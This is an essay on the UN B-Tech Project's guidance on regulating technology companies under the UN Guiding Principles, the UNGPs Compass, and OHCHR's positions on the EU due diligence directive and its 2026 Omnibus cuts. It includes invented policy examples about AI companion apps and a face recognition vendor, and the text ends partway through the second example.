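# The UN B-Tech Project on State Regulation, Mandatory Due Diligence and the EU AI Act

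## The Guiding Principles and the case for a smart mix, 2011 to 2022

The B-Tech Project applies the UN Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights (UNGPs) of 2011 to technology companies. The Office of the UN High Commissioner for Human Rights (OHCHR) has run it since 2019. Its staff write guidance, consult governments, companies and civil society groups, and host a forum where technology companies compare their practices. B-Tech argues that states should combine binding law with guidance, incentives and other softer measures, a combination that UN documents call a "smart mix". Both the phrase and the argument come from the UNGPs.

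John Ruggie, a Harvard political scientist, wrote the UNGPs as the UN Secretary-General's special representative on business and human rights, a post he held from 2005 to 2011. The Human Rights Council, the UN's intergovernmental human rights body, endorsed them unanimously on 16 June 2011. They consist of 31 principles with commentary, grouped into three pillars. Pillar I is the duty of states to protect people against human rights abuse by third parties, including businesses. Pillar II is the responsibility of companies to respect human rights, which means not infringing them and addressing any harm they are involved in. Pillar III is access to remedy, through courts or other complaint procedures, for people whom businesses have harmed.

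The United Nations' *Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights* (2011) are not a treaty and, by their own terms, neither create new obligations in international law nor weaken those that states already have. The pillars nonetheless differ in legal weight, and Pillar I restates duties that already bind states. A company's abuse does not by itself put the state in breach, but the state can be in breach if it fails to take appropriate steps to prevent, investigate, punish and redress the abuse. States generally have discretion over which steps to take.

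Pillar II has no such basis. It is a standard of expected conduct for every company, of any size, in any country, whether or not the local government meets its own duties. Whether anyone can sue a company for falling short depends mostly on national law. OHCHR's *The practical application of the Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights* (2022), a report on technology companies, describes the UNGPs as "the authoritative global standard". OHCHR attributed that authority to the Council's unanimous vote and to support from business and other groups, so the authority is political. A company can ignore Pillar II without breaking any law, unless a legislature has written the expectation into one.

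### What the standard expects of companies

The core of that expectation is human rights due diligence. In ordinary commercial use, due diligence means checking a deal for risks to the buyer. Ruggie changed the meaning so that a company has to look for risks to other people, including risks that may never harm the company.

The process has four steps, which a company repeats for as long as it operates. First, the company identifies and assesses the harms it is causing or might cause, with help from experts and the people who might be harmed. It does this before launching a product or entering a new market, and at intervals afterwards. Second, it acts on the findings, which requires someone in the company with the responsibility and budget to respond. Third, it tracks whether the response works, using indicators and feedback from inside and outside the company. Fourth, it communicates what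 it has done, in a formal report if its operations carry a risk of severe harm.

For technology companies, OHCHR emphasized what happens after the sale, because digital products cause harm mostly through their use. An employer may use social networking tools to watch and intimidate staff, or a state may use a company's technology for extrajudicial surveillance. Due diligence therefore has to cover customers as well as suppliers. It also has to start early, since OHCHR counted design, development, marketing and licensing among the activities for which a company is directly responsible.

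How much a company should do about a harm depends on its part in it. A company that causes a harm should stop or prevent it. A company that contributes to a harm done by someone else should stop contributing and use its leverage (its ability to change the other party's conduct) to reduce any remaining harm. If a company contributed nothing, but the harm is directly linked to its product or service through a business partner, it should still use its leverage. If it has too little, it can try to gain more by offering the partner incentives or joining with other firms. If that fails, it should consider ending the relationship, after weighing the harm that leaving might do. The biggest practical difference is that only a company that caused or contributed to a harm is expected to help repair it.

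For software, the line between contribution and linkage is hard to draw, and the 2011 text offers no test for it. If an employer spies on staff by abusing an ordinary messaging product, the vendor appears to be linked to the harm. But if the vendor designed or advertised the product for covert monitoring, it appears to have contributed to the harm and owes the victims a share in the remedy. OHCHR B-Tech's *Taking action to address human rights risks related to end use* takes the view that a company can cause or contribute to a harm even when a third party is using its product. It advises companies to take all reasonable steps in design, promotion and sale to avoid doing so.

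A company that cannot address every harm at once should begin with the most severe harms and those that delay would make irreversible. Severity depends on how grave the harm is, how many people it affects, and whether they can be restored to their previous situation. It is judged relative to the other harms the company has found, and the company should still address the less severe ones later. Small companies are not exempt. A surveillance vendor with thirty employees may use simpler procedures than a multinational, but if its product can do severe harm, it needs safeguards proportionate to that harm.

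### What Guiding Principle 3 asks of states

Guiding Principle 3 gives governments four tasks. They should enforce laws that require companies to respect human rights, or that have this effect, and periodically assess those laws and close any gaps. They should ensure that other business law, such as corporate law, does not hinder companies from respecting human rights. They should give companies effective guidance. They should also encourage companies, "and where appropriate require" them, to communicate how they address their human rights impacts.

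The phrase "smart mix" appears in the commentary to the principle, not in the principle itself. Ruggie wrote there that states should not assume that companies always prefer state inaction, and should consider "a smart mix of measures – national and international, mandatory and voluntary". Home et al. (2022) trace proposals for smart mixes to work by Gunningham and others in 1998, and credit the UNGPs with bringing the concept into the mainstream.

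The 2011 text is more cautious about compulsory due diligence than later debates might suggest. Under Principle 3, states should, "where appropriate", require companies to communicate how they address their human rights impacts. Compulsory due diligence appears under Principle 4, for companies that the state owns, controls or substantially supports, and in the commentary on conflict zones. A general due diligence law, like the directive the EU later adopted, is consistent with the UNGPs, but none of the principles requires one.

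### The principles applied to technology

OHCHR B-Tech's *Bridging governance gaps in the age of technology* (2021), a paper on the state duty to protect with five headline points, applied this framework to technology regulation. OHCHR made much the same case to the Human Rights Council in a report dated 21 April 2022 (A/HRC/50/56). The 2021 paper is the project's own, while the report has greater standing because the Council requested it in a resolution and OHCHR drew on 37 submissions and a two-day consultation to prepare it. The report also contains most of the concrete examples.

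B-Tech begins by stating that the duty to protect covers abuses involving technology companies, and warns that states should not, "intentionally or otherwise, roll back human rights protections" in fulfilling it. People whom OHCHR consulted for the 2022 report complained of broad and vague definitions in laws, excessive penalties that extended to company staff personally, and duties to remove content on strict deadlines or by automated means without safeguards. For example, a platform that faces a heavy fine for leaving an unlawful post online, but no penalty for deleting a lawful one, will delete too much. OHCHR reported these complaints as stakeholders' concerns and did not rule on any particular law.

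B-Tech described the smart mix as regulation with accompanying guidance, incentives and transparency requirements, and OHCHR gave examples in 2022. A growing number of states had passed or were considering laws that would in effect require companies in all sectors to disclose whether they had due diligence systems and what those systems achieved. Others were drafting rules on data protection and artificial intelligence. As an incentive, some states had made export credit, the public finance that supports sales abroad, partly conditional on due diligence. OHCHR did not name these states or say how strictly they applied the condition. It gave a more specific example of guidance, the US State Department's published advice to help companies keep foreign governments from misusing products with surveillance capabilities.

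B-Tech also wanted states to write the UNGPs' expectation of due diligence into their technology rules instead of inventing a new standard each time. OHCHR reasoned that companies could plan for an expectation that was the same in every country, and that competitors could not gain by ignoring it. People at risk would also know what to expect of companies.

The fourth headline concerns public money. A state that funds, contracts with or buys from a technology company has leverage over it that an ordinary regulator lacks, and B-Tech urged states to use it. OHCHR gave the example of public health, where governments could use their purchasing to push for privacy-friendly apps. This protects privacy only if governments want it protected, and OHCHR also mentioned the dispute over governments' own demands for access to data in COVID-19 tracking apps.

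The last element is policy coherence, along with the capacity to act on it. For OHCHR this meant that ministries and agencies, national and local, should coordinate, and that a state should stay consistent when it negotiates trade and investment agreements. National human rights institutions could supply expertise that ministries lack. Coherence between states also matters because digital services cross borders. Here OHCHR pointed to the Freedom Online Coalition, a group of governments that seeks common positions on internet freedom.

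### Why mix at all

The case for combining these instruments starts from the weaknesses of each. In the commentary to Principle 3, Ruggie called the failure to enforce existing laws, on matters such as discrimination, labour and privacy, "often a significant legal gap". Law also tends to come late. The Business & Human Rights Resource Centre observed in *The case for mandatory regulation* that technology firms have often grown faster than the law, leaving governments to depend on self-regulation, courts and measures taken after the damage is done. OHCHR described government responses to digital technology as mostly reactive and ad hoc.

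A badly drafted law can even make companies less able to prevent harm. In his *Keynote Address* to an EU conference in Brussels, Ruggie (2019) warned that if lead companies feared liability for any harm in their value chains, whatever their own part in it, they would have a reason to keep their distance from suppliers. They would then lose the leverage that the whole scheme relies on.

Self-regulation also fails because nobody outside the company can hold it to a fixed standard. Some technology companies publish transparency reports, but OHCHR heard in 2022 that surveillance companies were becoming less open. It also heard that the public had too little detail about technology companies' due diligence to tell whether it worked. A legal duty alone does not solve this problem. Ruggie said that many of the first European laws on reporting and due diligence "leave a lot to the imagination" of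 company staff, consultants and campaigners, and that, with few exceptions, non-compliance had no consequences. He wanted states to specify what meaningful implementation looks like, so that firms would stop setting their own standards and telling stories about them.

I think that last point is the strongest part of the case, because it shows why the measures need each other. A company can learn from guidance what its legal duty involves, and the duty gives it a reason to read the guidance. Weiner et al. (2023), who studied smart mixes for sustainability in value chains, concluded that their effectiveness depends on how strongly the component measures relate to one another. The same lesson applies to technology regulation, though they did not study it. For example, an export credit agency that requires due diligence without an agreed standard for it will collect paperwork but be unable to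 judge whether the due diligence was adequate.

### Whether the phrase rules anything out

A sceptic could still object that "smart mix" would describe almost any policy, since most governments already have some labour law, some guidance and a few voluntary codes. In a draft commentary on the UNGPs, the legal scholar Backer (2024) reads Principle 3 as a range of options with no hierarchy or preference among them, which leaves the choice to politics. The *Guidance on National Action Plans on Business and Human Rights* (2017), written for governments drawing up such plans, is about as broad. It describes finding a smart mix as respecting legal obligations and taking into account "all possible measures".

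The looseness of the term "smart mix" has had consequences. Ruggie complained in 2019 that people often used it to mean voluntary measures alone. Shift's *Fulfilling the State Duty to Protect* found that most national action plans were lists of what governments were already doing. Shift is a non-profit that works on the UNGPs, and Ruggie chaired its board.

Shift also gives the best reply, which is that a government has to consider all four kinds of measure, binding and non-binding, domestic and international, and cannot simply pick those that suit it or that it already has. Shift therefore argues that the duty to protect necessarily involves national legislation and regulation, with the enforcement, incentives and guidance to make them work. Ruggie drew the same conclusion from the text of the Guiding Principles, where Principle 1 calls for effective legislation and regulation, and Principle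 3 for periodic review of whether they are adequate. Rees (2019) made the same point in *Caroline Rees’ Remarks at the 2019 Expert Conference on Sustainable Supply Chains*, saying that the word "mix" matters as much as the word "smart".

This rules out the voluntary-only reading. It also lets critics check whether a government has followed Principle 3, because one that has never assessed its laws for gaps has not, however many initiatives it can list. But the reply does not settle which law to pass. A smart mix could include a statute that only makes companies publish a report, or one that lets victims sue over poor due diligence. Shift concedes that the UNGPs do not require mandatory due diligence, but argues for it on practical grounds. It says a mandate gets the attention of senior management, puts competitors on an equal footing and, where the law includes civil liability, gives injured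 people a legal claim. Those reasons come from Shift's own experience, and a government could weigh them differently without contradicting the UNGPs. A narrower version of Backer's reading therefore still holds. The UNGPs set a minimum of effective and regularly reviewed law, and anything beyond that is a political choice.

OHCHR evidently saw that lawmakers needed more guidance. In the 2022 report, it announced that B-Tech was developing a tool policymakers could use to check a draft law or an incentive scheme against the UNGPs. This work led to the guide known as the UNGPs Compass.

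## Guidance for lawmakers, from the 2021 consultations to the UNGPs Compass

B-Tech had been discussing this tool with outside experts since at least September 2021, when its working title was the "UNGPs check". It presented the idea at a consultation held with the Geneva Academy, a centre for international humanitarian and human rights law, and the Europe office of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a digital rights group. Lene Wendland, OHCHR's chief of business and human rights, said the tool would give states "a roadmap" for checking that their policies on technology companies aligned with the UNGPs, according to the Geneva Academy's *Engaging Policy Makers on Tech Regulation using the UNGPs* (2021).

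The participants applied the idea to the EU's draft Digital Services Act (DSA), which sets rules for online platforms and other intermediaries. They thought the EU's choices would matter elsewhere because one jurisdiction's rules shape how people interpret the corporate responsibility to respect human rights, and that interpretation can influence other jurisdictions' laws.

B-Tech had a draft of the tool for comment by early 2022, as the Geneva Academy's *Placing Human Rights at the Centre of New Tech Regulations* (2022) reported after a further consultation. The tool had been renamed the "UNGPs compass" by the time OHCHR presented it that November at the annual UN Forum on Business and Human Rights. In its notice for the session, OHCHR (2022) said the tool should inform the choice of policy options for draft laws and incentive schemes. Officials could therefore use it while writing a law,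 as well as to check a finished draft.

Richard Howitt, a former member of the European Parliament, reported from the Forum for Sustainable Brands that the draft would go online for public comment within two weeks. Lisa Hsin, an Oxford researcher who had helped write it, argued there that technology companies had become infrastructure, like railways. She said that they govern parts of people's lives and that there is an imbalance of information between them and citizens.

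### The brief of April 2022

Much of the thinking behind the tool appears in an April 2022 research brief, *Regulating Business Conduct in the Technology Sector*, by Isabel Ebert, an adviser to B-Tech, and Ana Beduschi, then a senior research fellow at the Geneva Academy. They drew on five consultations, including a session at the 2021 UN Forum on Business and Human Rights, where the organisers wanted to know what the "building blocks" of a legislative process should be (UN Forum on Business and Human Rights, *Building blocks for tech regulation*, 2021). Ebert and Beduschi recorded what stakeholders thought of technology laws but did not measure the laws' effects, so a "gap" in the brief is something participants found missing from a law, not evidence that its absence harmed anyone.

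The brief makes seven points. Technology laws often protect too narrow a range of rights. For example, a data protection act may safeguard privacy but do nothing about an algorithm that discriminates using lawfully collected data. The laws use due diligence terms inconsistently. They also tend to cover only one tier of the value chain, so a duty on a product's developer may not reach the firm that sells it or the customer that uses it. Many lack enforcement mechanisms or measures to support the legal duty. Some list forbidden activities, whereas Ebert and Beduschi would prefer laws that require a process. The brief also calls for engagement with stakeholders, including people at risk, and for clear provisions on remedy. The Geneva Academy's *Aligning Regulations of Business Conduct in the Technology Sector with Human Rights*, which announced the brief, also lists the lack of a "balancing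 test", presumably a way to weigh conflicting rights.

### Why "human rights due diligence" and not "risk assessment"

The DSA uses the heading "due diligence obligations", but the central duty it places on the largest platforms is to assess "systemic risks". Ebert and Beduschi wanted laws to use the term "human rights due diligence" instead.

A risk assessment covers only the first of the four steps of due diligence. If a law requires nothing more, a platform can comply by accurately documenting the harm it does, even if it does nothing to reduce that harm. The EU's DSA also requires the largest platforms to reduce the risks they find, submit to independent audits and publish reports, but another country might copy the risk assessment requirement without the other duties.

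It also matters whose risk the company is assessing, since a law that requires only a "risk assessment" could be read to mean risks to the company itself. The DSA's systemic risks include harm to fundamental rights, along with others such as the spread of illegal content. At the 2021 consultation, Iverna McGowan, who directed the Center for Democracy & Technology's Europe office, wanted a clearer obligation for companies to scrutinise government orders to take down content and resist those that violate human rights. Suppose a government orders a platform to remove videos of a protest. A platform looking for harm to people's rights has to consider whether the order is the risk, rather than treating the videos as the risk, as it would if it were looking for illegal content.

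Finally, using the established term lets regulators and courts draw on existing UN guidance when they interpret the law, consistent with B-Tech's earlier call for a common standard.

Still, using the right label does not make a law strong. Even without the label, the DSA is stronger than many laws that use it.

### Why fixed lists date quickly

Ebert and Beduschi object that fixed lists go out of date. Lawmakers can only list the harms and technologies they know about, and a company can change its product much faster than a parliament can amend a statute. If a law banned facial recognition in public places, for example, a vendor could legally switch to software that identifies people by the way they walk, which would be just as bad for a protester who wants to stay anonymous. Any law written around a particular device or technique has the same problem.

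Due diligence avoids this because the duty does not depend on the product. The company must look for harm in whatever it sells, and look again when the product or its use changes. A later book chapter, *Putting Private Sector Responsibility in the Mix* (Ebert and Hsin, 2023), similarly called for a "principled but adaptable regime" for AI.

Due diligence requirements also have weaknesses. The company looks for risks itself, and a regulator may struggle to prove that it did not look hard enough. A ban is easier to understand and enforce. Some uses of technology are also so harmful that due diligence could not make them acceptable, and OHCHR has supported bans on some uses of AI. The argument for due diligence is therefore strongest against laws that consist only of a list. A legislature can ban the worst uses it knows about and require due diligence for everything else.

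### From Ebert's paper to the finished guide

Work on the tool continued after the 2022 Forum, with expert focus groups in autumn 2023. Ebert (2024) wrote *Fostering Business Respect for Human Rights in AI Governance and Beyond* to inform B-Tech, and the Harvard Kennedy School published it on 18 April 2024. Its subtitle, "A Compass for Policymakers", makes it easy to confuse with the official guide. B-Tech staff commented on the paper, but it is Ebert's own work and does not represent OHCHR's position.

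The official guide was probably published between April 2024 and May 2026, but the exact date is unclear. Ebert thanked people for contributing to "the development of the UNGPs compass", which suggests that it was still unfinished in April 2024. An undated article in UN Today also called it "upcoming". OHCHR had finished it by May 2026.

OHCHR's *UNGPs Compass for tech regulation* divides preparing a law into four stages. Policymakers define the problem and their objective, look for gaps in existing law, choose a smart mix of measures, and design oversight and accountability. OHCHR wants them to rely on evidence throughout and to involve affected communities, civil society and experts.

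### An invented example: companion apps for minors

The following example is invented, including the state, its laws and the evidence. A government is considering a law on AI companion apps, which are chatbots that play a friend or romantic partner. Newspapers have reported that children are becoming attached to the chatbots, and a minister has promised to ban the apps for anyone under 16.

**Define the problem and objective.** The minister has started with a solution, so officials first have to identify the problem. They talk to teenagers who use the apps, parents, child psychiatrists and developers, and hear four complaints. A few apps have encouraged suicide when users talked about it. Some have sent sexual messages to 13-year-olds. Many plead with users not to log off, and most use the conversations to target advertising.

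OHCHR advises ranking such risks by severity. Encouraging suicide is much rarer than the pleading but ranks first because death is irreversible. The ranking does not determine the objective, which is a political judgement. Some teenagers told officials that they use the apps to talk about things they cannot discuss at home. One government might therefore aim to make the apps safe for minors, while another with the same evidence might decide that children should not have simulated relationships at all. In this example, the government chooses to make the apps safe.

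OHCHR suggests **analysing gaps in existing law** by reviewing data protection, cybercrime, corporate, commercial and labour law, as well as rules on online content, and asking whether each law works in practice. The officials find that the data protection act already bans advertising based on children's private conversations, but that the regulator has never brought a case against an app. The regulator needs more staff, since a new ban would only repeat the existing one.

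In other areas, there is no law to apply. The criminal offence of grooming requires a human offender. Content rules cover what users post, but not what a company's own chatbot writes. Product safety law covers toys but not software, so a talking doll has to pass a safety test, but the chatbot inside it would not have to if it ran on a phone. The government now has fewer things to legislate on than the minister assumed.

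The officials next work out how each company is involved in the harm, because OHCHR wants regulation to reflect these differences. The app company causes harm by designing a character that pleads with children to stay. The developer of the underlying language model may contribute to dangerous answers if it licensed the model for use with children while knowing that it lacked safeguards. An app store that only distributes the app is more likely to be directly linked to the harm than to cause or contribute to it.

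The government therefore proposes different duties for each company. The app company must carry out human rights due diligence before launch and after every major change to the model, publish a summary, and compensate children for harm that proper due diligence would have prevented. The model developer must test for known dangers and warn its customers about them. The app store must use its leverage by removing apps that ignore the regulator's orders, but owes no compensation if it is only linked to the harm. The government also asks clinicians and companies to write a voluntary standard for handling conversations about suicide, because medical advice will change more often than the statute.

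This stage narrows the choice, because a voluntary code alone would be hard to defend after the officials have found that no law covers what a chatbot writes. But several different laws would still fit, including the minister's ban. The ban would be simpler to explain, but every adult user might have to give up some privacy to prove their age, and the teenagers who find the apps helpful would lose them. The government also has to decide whether a company should pay only when its due diligence was poor, or whenever its app harms a child. OHCHR includes liability rules among the possible measures, but how much of the risk to move from families to companies is again a political question.

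**Design oversight and accountability.** The government puts the data protection regulator in charge of enforcement and gives it a larger budget and the power to demand test results and order changes to an app. Children can complain without a parent's permission, since a 15-year-old may have told the app something she has not told her parents. The government also has to limit the regulator's powers, because inspectors with free access to the conversations could read children's most private thoughts. The bill therefore requires inspectors to work with anonymised samples unless a court allows more.

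The bill schedules a review after two years, based on complaints and safety test results. If the review shows that most children have moved to foreign apps outside the regulator's reach, officials will have to return to the first stage and ask whether the objective was realistic.

### Use by legislatures

There is no public record of a legislature using the Compass to draft or check a law. The closest thing to a trial was the discussion of the draft DSA at a 2021 consultation, which took place before B-Tech had written the Compass.

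B-Tech and Harvard's Carr-Ryan Center for Human Rights held a roundtable in Geneva in January 2026 on whether the UNGPs could still guide technology companies. Yoder and Gates's (2026) account of the roundtable covers regulation, litigation and public procurement but does not mention the Compass. They report that participants broadly doubted that regulation could keep pace with technology. Participants also thought that courts and complaint procedures were poorly equipped for large-scale digital harms, because victims often cannot tell who is responsible, cases cross borders, and judges may lack the technical expertise. Requiring due diligence helps with pace, since a legislature does not have to amend the duty for every new product, but it helps much less when victims cannot find out which company to sue.

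## OHCHR on the EU due diligence directive, 2021 to 2026

While B-Tech was working on the Compass, the EU was writing the Corporate Sustainability Due Diligence Directive (CSDDD), and OHCHR tried to influence it from the start. The CSDDD obliges large companies in every sector, from clothing to software, to look for harm to people and the environment and to act on what they find. Because it is a directive, it binds companies only through the national laws that member states pass to implement it. For technology, OHCHR's most important request was that the law cover what customers do with a product. That request failed in 2024, before anyone had proposed cutting the directive back.

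### Early advice, 2021 and 2022

In March 2021 the European Parliament asked the European Commission, which drafts EU laws, to propose a due diligence law, and attached a model text. OHCHR (2021) sent the Commission its recommendations on 2 July. OHCHR agreed with the Parliament that the duty should cover the entire value chain, from suppliers upstream to distributors and customers downstream. Most of its objections were to the process the Parliament had set out.

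The model law treated a company's "due diligence strategy" as separate from identifying the harms it was involved in, although under the UNGPs the findings come first. It also used leverage only to limit how far a company's due diligence had to go, whereas OHCHR wanted companies to look for ways to increase their leverage and then use it. OHCHR also reminded the Commission that this kind of due diligence is meant to prevent harm to people, and asked it to design liability rules that would improve what companies do in practice.

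The Commission published its draft on 23 February 2022. According to the text in EU Monitor's *Legal provisions of COM(2022)71* (2022), the draft covered only business partners within the value chain with whom the company had an "established business relationship". The UNGPs have no such condition. A single sale of spyware to an interior ministry might not have counted as an established relationship, although it could do far more harm than a twenty-year relationship with an office furniture supplier.

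OHCHR (2022) replied on 23 May with concerns in five areas: the companies covered, the subjects covered, the action required of companies, enforcement and remedy, and stakeholder engagement. Its general argument was that further compromises in Brussels should not alter the key components of the UNGPs, which owed their broad support to a bargain that states, companies and other groups had reached over years. OHCHR admitted that it was hard to turn a flexible standard into a law with enough legal certainty. It did not address a weakness in its argument. Governments endorsed the UNGPs in 2011 as a non-binding standard, and some of them might have bargained harder over a law.

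### Why the use of a product matters

By September 2022, some of those lobbying on the draft directive wanted it to exclude downstream harm altogether. OHCHR responded through B-Tech with a note on downstream due diligence, dated 13 September. OHCHR's summary, *UN Human Rights voices concerns over possible exclusion of downstream impacts* (2022), first objects that the exclusion would conflict with the UNGPs and could undermine international agreement on what companies are responsible for. OHCHR also argued that it would defeat the EU's aims of encouraging responsible conduct throughout global value chains and avoiding different rules in each country. It added that the law would miss serious harms, such as discrimination by algorithms, and lag behind companies that already checked how customers used their products.

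The point about missed harms matters most for technology, because digital products do most of their harm when customers use them. The programmers who write a face recognition system may have safe offices and good salaries, while the person whom police arrest after a false match has never dealt with the company. Technology also has upstream victims, including miners and badly paid data labellers. But if a due diligence law does not cover what happens after the sale, companies will not have to examine many of the worst harms.

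Campaigners made the same case during the final negotiations, in the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *BHRRC calls for the CSDDD to cover downstream impacts of technology*. Their full letter, the Centre's *CSDDD downstream impacts of technology*, added that the AI Act left gaps in accountability and remedy, especially for people outside the EU.

A manufacturer cannot follow every product it sells, so it is fair to ask whether companies can do this work. OHCHR said that its note contained examples of companies doing it. The Danish Institute for Human Rights' *Downstream due diligence helps companies stay on top* gives separate examples. Ericsson, which makes telecommunications equipment, screens for human rights risks during sales. The wind turbine manufacturer Vestas has a tool for assessing customers in emerging markets. Both examples show that a company can ask questions before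 it signs a contract, but they are weaker evidence that it can control what happens afterwards. Software companies are often better able to do that than manufacturers, because their customers return for updates, support and licence renewals.

### The final call and the law of 2024

In October 2023, near the end of negotiations, OHCHR made four requests in its *Final Call for Alignment of the EU Corporate Sustainability Due Diligence Directive* (2023). Companies should start with the most severe and most likely harms anywhere in the value chain, with no loophole for harms that occur when other people use their products. The law should distinguish between causing a harm, contributing to it and being linked to it. Affected people should have a central role, including when a company decides whether to leave a business partner. The law should provide for both supervision by public authorities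 and civil liability, which would let victims sue for damages.

OHCHR also warned against relying too heavily on contracts and audits. A contract that puts duties on a business partner does little good if the company's own business model is the problem. For example, a vendor that charges police for each face they scan can limit scanning in the contract, but it earns more when police exceed the limit. Nor did OHCHR want the law to encourage companies to abandon difficult partners when they could work with them to reduce the harm.

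Negotiators reached a deal on the directive, but by February 2024 it was unclear whether enough governments would support it. Volker Türk, the UN High Commissioner for Human Rights, publicly asked EU leaders to approve it (OHCHR, *UN Human Rights Chief urges EU leaders to approve key business*, 2024). The EU adopted the directive on 13 June 2024.

OHCHR had secured much of what it wanted in the directive, which set out a due diligence process recognisable from the UNGPs and provided for supervisory authorities and a right to sue. The directive also distinguished harms that a company causes alone or jointly from those that only its business partners cause.

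But the EU did not adopt OHCHR's position on downstream harm. The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/1760 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025), the text before the later cuts, replaced "value chain" with "chain of activities". Downstream, this term covers only the distribution, transport and storage of a product, and only when a business partner does this for the company or on its behalf. It can cover the delivery of a surveillance camera, but not a customer's use of it, such as police filming a demonstration. For products under export controls, which can include surveillance technology, the term excludes even distribution once the authorities have approved the export.

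The directive may offer a partial way round this, because it also requires companies to address harm from their own operations and lists changes to "design and distribution practices" among the measures they may have to take. A lawyer could argue that harm from a biased algorithm arises from the developer's own design work, even though it occurs only once a customer uses the product. This argument would help with product defects, but much less with a customer's deliberate misuse of a product that works perfectly. Courts are unlikely to settle the question soon, as the national laws will not apply until 2029.

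### The case for cutting the directive, and OHCHR's reply

On 26 February 2025, seven months after the directive entered into force, the Commission proposed to cut it back as part of a package known as the Omnibus. The package was meant to reduce companies' obligations and make them more competitive, according to the UN Special Rapporteur on Human Rights Defenders' *EU Commission's Omnibus Proposal* (2025). The rapporteur, an independent expert who does not speak for OHCHR, called the proposed changes to the directive "extremely regressive".

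EU lawmakers later explained the cuts in the preamble to *Directive (EU) 2026/470 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), known as Omnibus I. They cited a report on European competitiveness that had called the due diligence framework "a major source of regulatory burden". They reasoned that the largest companies have the most influence over their value chains, the greatest impact and the most money to spend on due diligence. They also worried about a "trickle-down effect" on smaller firms. A company with 80 employees, for example, may be exempt from the directive but still have to answer questionnaires from a dozen large customers that must comply with it. The lawmakers also wanted to give companies two years to study the Commission's guidelines before the duties applied.

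In its May 2025 commentary, OHCHR (2025) called the aim of simplification understandable and said that some adjustments might be warranted. Türk made the same concession in the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *UN High Commissioner for Human Rights urges EU to protect corporate sustainability*, while praising the CSDDD as the world's most ambitious initiative of its kind. But OHCHR objected strongly to three of the proposed changes.

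**The limit to direct suppliers.** The Commission wanted companies to generally make in-depth assessments only of their direct business partners, or "tier one". OHCHR replied that the main risks usually lie beyond tier one, for example where raw materials come from. A phone maker's direct supplier may be a well-run assembly plant, while children dig the cobalt for the batteries several tiers up the chain. OHCHR also doubted that the limit would simplify anything, because companies would still have to map their whole chain for risks and would then need a more complicated procedure to decide which of them to assess.

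At least one large company agreed. Claus Teilmann Petersen of the clothing retailer Bestseller said in the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Paper pushers or change makers* that the limit would misallocate resources, because the industry's worst risks are often beyond its direct suppliers.

Beyond tier one, a company would have had to investigate only if it had "plausible information" about harm. OHCHR pointed out that trade unions and civil society groups would often have to supply this information. The proposal would therefore have moved work from companies to organisations with much less money. It would also have protected people unequally. Workers with an independent union could get an investigation, while those in a country that imprisons union organisers might not, even if their employer treated them worse.

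The Commission proposed to delete the directive's EU-wide rule on civil liability. Under the 2024 text, a company was liable if it intentionally or negligently failed to prevent or end a harm and someone suffered damage as a result, but not if only its business partners had caused the damage. The Commission also proposed to delete two rules that made the liability rule easier to use. One let trade unions and non-governmental organisations bring cases for victims. The other made courts apply the directive's liability rules even when the law of a country outside the EU would otherwise govern the claim. Without that rule, if a data labeller in Kenya sues a German company in Germany, the court may have to apply Kenyan law.

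OHCHR argued that without a common rule, companies and victims would face more fragmented and uncertain law, and that the other two deletions would create barriers to remedy "without any clear benefits". Lawmakers answered in the preamble to Omnibus I that liability should be left to the member states under the principle of subsidiarity, by which the EU acts only where states cannot act well enough themselves. Yet they justified a uniform limit on fines by the need for a level playing field across the EU, and it is hard to see why that need would not also apply to compensation for victims.

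### What the EU adopted in 2026

The EU adopted Omnibus I on 24 February 2026. The main differences between the two versions of the directive are as follows.

| | 2024 text | After Omnibus I |
|---|---|---|
| EU companies covered | More than 1,000 employees and €450 million turnover | More than 5,000 employees and €1.5 billion turnover |
| Non-EU companies covered | More than €450 million turnover in the EU | More than €1.5 billion turnover in the EU |
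| Maximum fine | Set by each state, at no less than 5% of worldwide turnover | 3% of worldwide turnover in every state |
| When victims can sue | EU-wide rule | National law |
| Customers' use of a product | Outside the chain of activities | Outside the chain of activities |

The current text of the European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/1760 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) largely adopts OHCHR's position on direct suppliers. It contains neither the tier-one limit nor the "plausible information" trigger. A company begins with a "scoping exercise" to find the general areas of its operations and chain of activities where harm is most likely and most severe. It then assesses those areas in depth, however far along the chain they are. It may prioritise direct partners only when harm is equally likely or equally severe in several areas.

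However, the scoping exercise relies only on information reasonably available to the company, and lawmakers explained in Omnibus I that this generally rules out asking business partners. The exercise may therefore miss a harm that no journalist or union has reported, and lawmakers accepted that a company could miss a harm in this way without breaking the law. The problem OHCHR saw in the "plausible information" trigger partly remains.

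OHCHR lost on civil liability, and whether a victim has a claim now depends on the country. If national law makes a company liable for failing in its due diligence, the victim must receive full compensation. The European Union also kept some rules that help people who have a claim, such as at least five years to sue and court powers to make companies disclose evidence.

OHCHR's other requests had mixed results. Companies must consult affected people when they identify harms, draw up action plans and decide on remedies. They do not have to do so when deciding whether to suspend a business relationship, although OHCHR had wanted this in 2023. The most drastic step the directive now requires is suspension, during which the company should keep trying to solve the problem. This fits OHCHR's wish to keep companies from simply ending the relationship.

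Omnibus I also bars member states from imposing stricter general due diligence duties on the core points or regulating due diligence across an entire sector, but they can still make rules for "specific products, services or situations". A parliament could probably require due diligence on the use of face recognition software, for example, but not on everything the technology industry sells. This exception may be important for governments that want the smart mix B-Tech recommends.

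Member states have until 26 July 2028 to pass their laws, which will apply to companies a year later. The Commission must publish its general guidelines by July 2027. *CSDDD guidelines consultation* (2026), the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's August response, argued that not knowing all of one's suppliers is no excuse for inaction. By July 2031 the Commission must also report on whether to lower the thresholds again, cover companies in high-risk sectors and revise the definition of "chain of activities". That report will be the next scheduled opportunity to reconsider downstream harm.

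### An invented example: a face recognition vendor

Suppose an EU company with 3,000 employees and a turnover of €800 million sells face recognition software to a police force in another EU country. The company has been this size for several years and has no parent company. The police use the software to scan 200,000 people a month at railway stations and compare them with a list of wanted suspects. On the vendor's default setting, the software wrongly matches one innocent person in 1,000, or about 200 people a month. To catch more suspects, the police choose a looser setting that wrongly matches one in 100, which puts about 2,000 innocent people a month at risk of being stopped. The police also add the organisers of a protest movement to the list.

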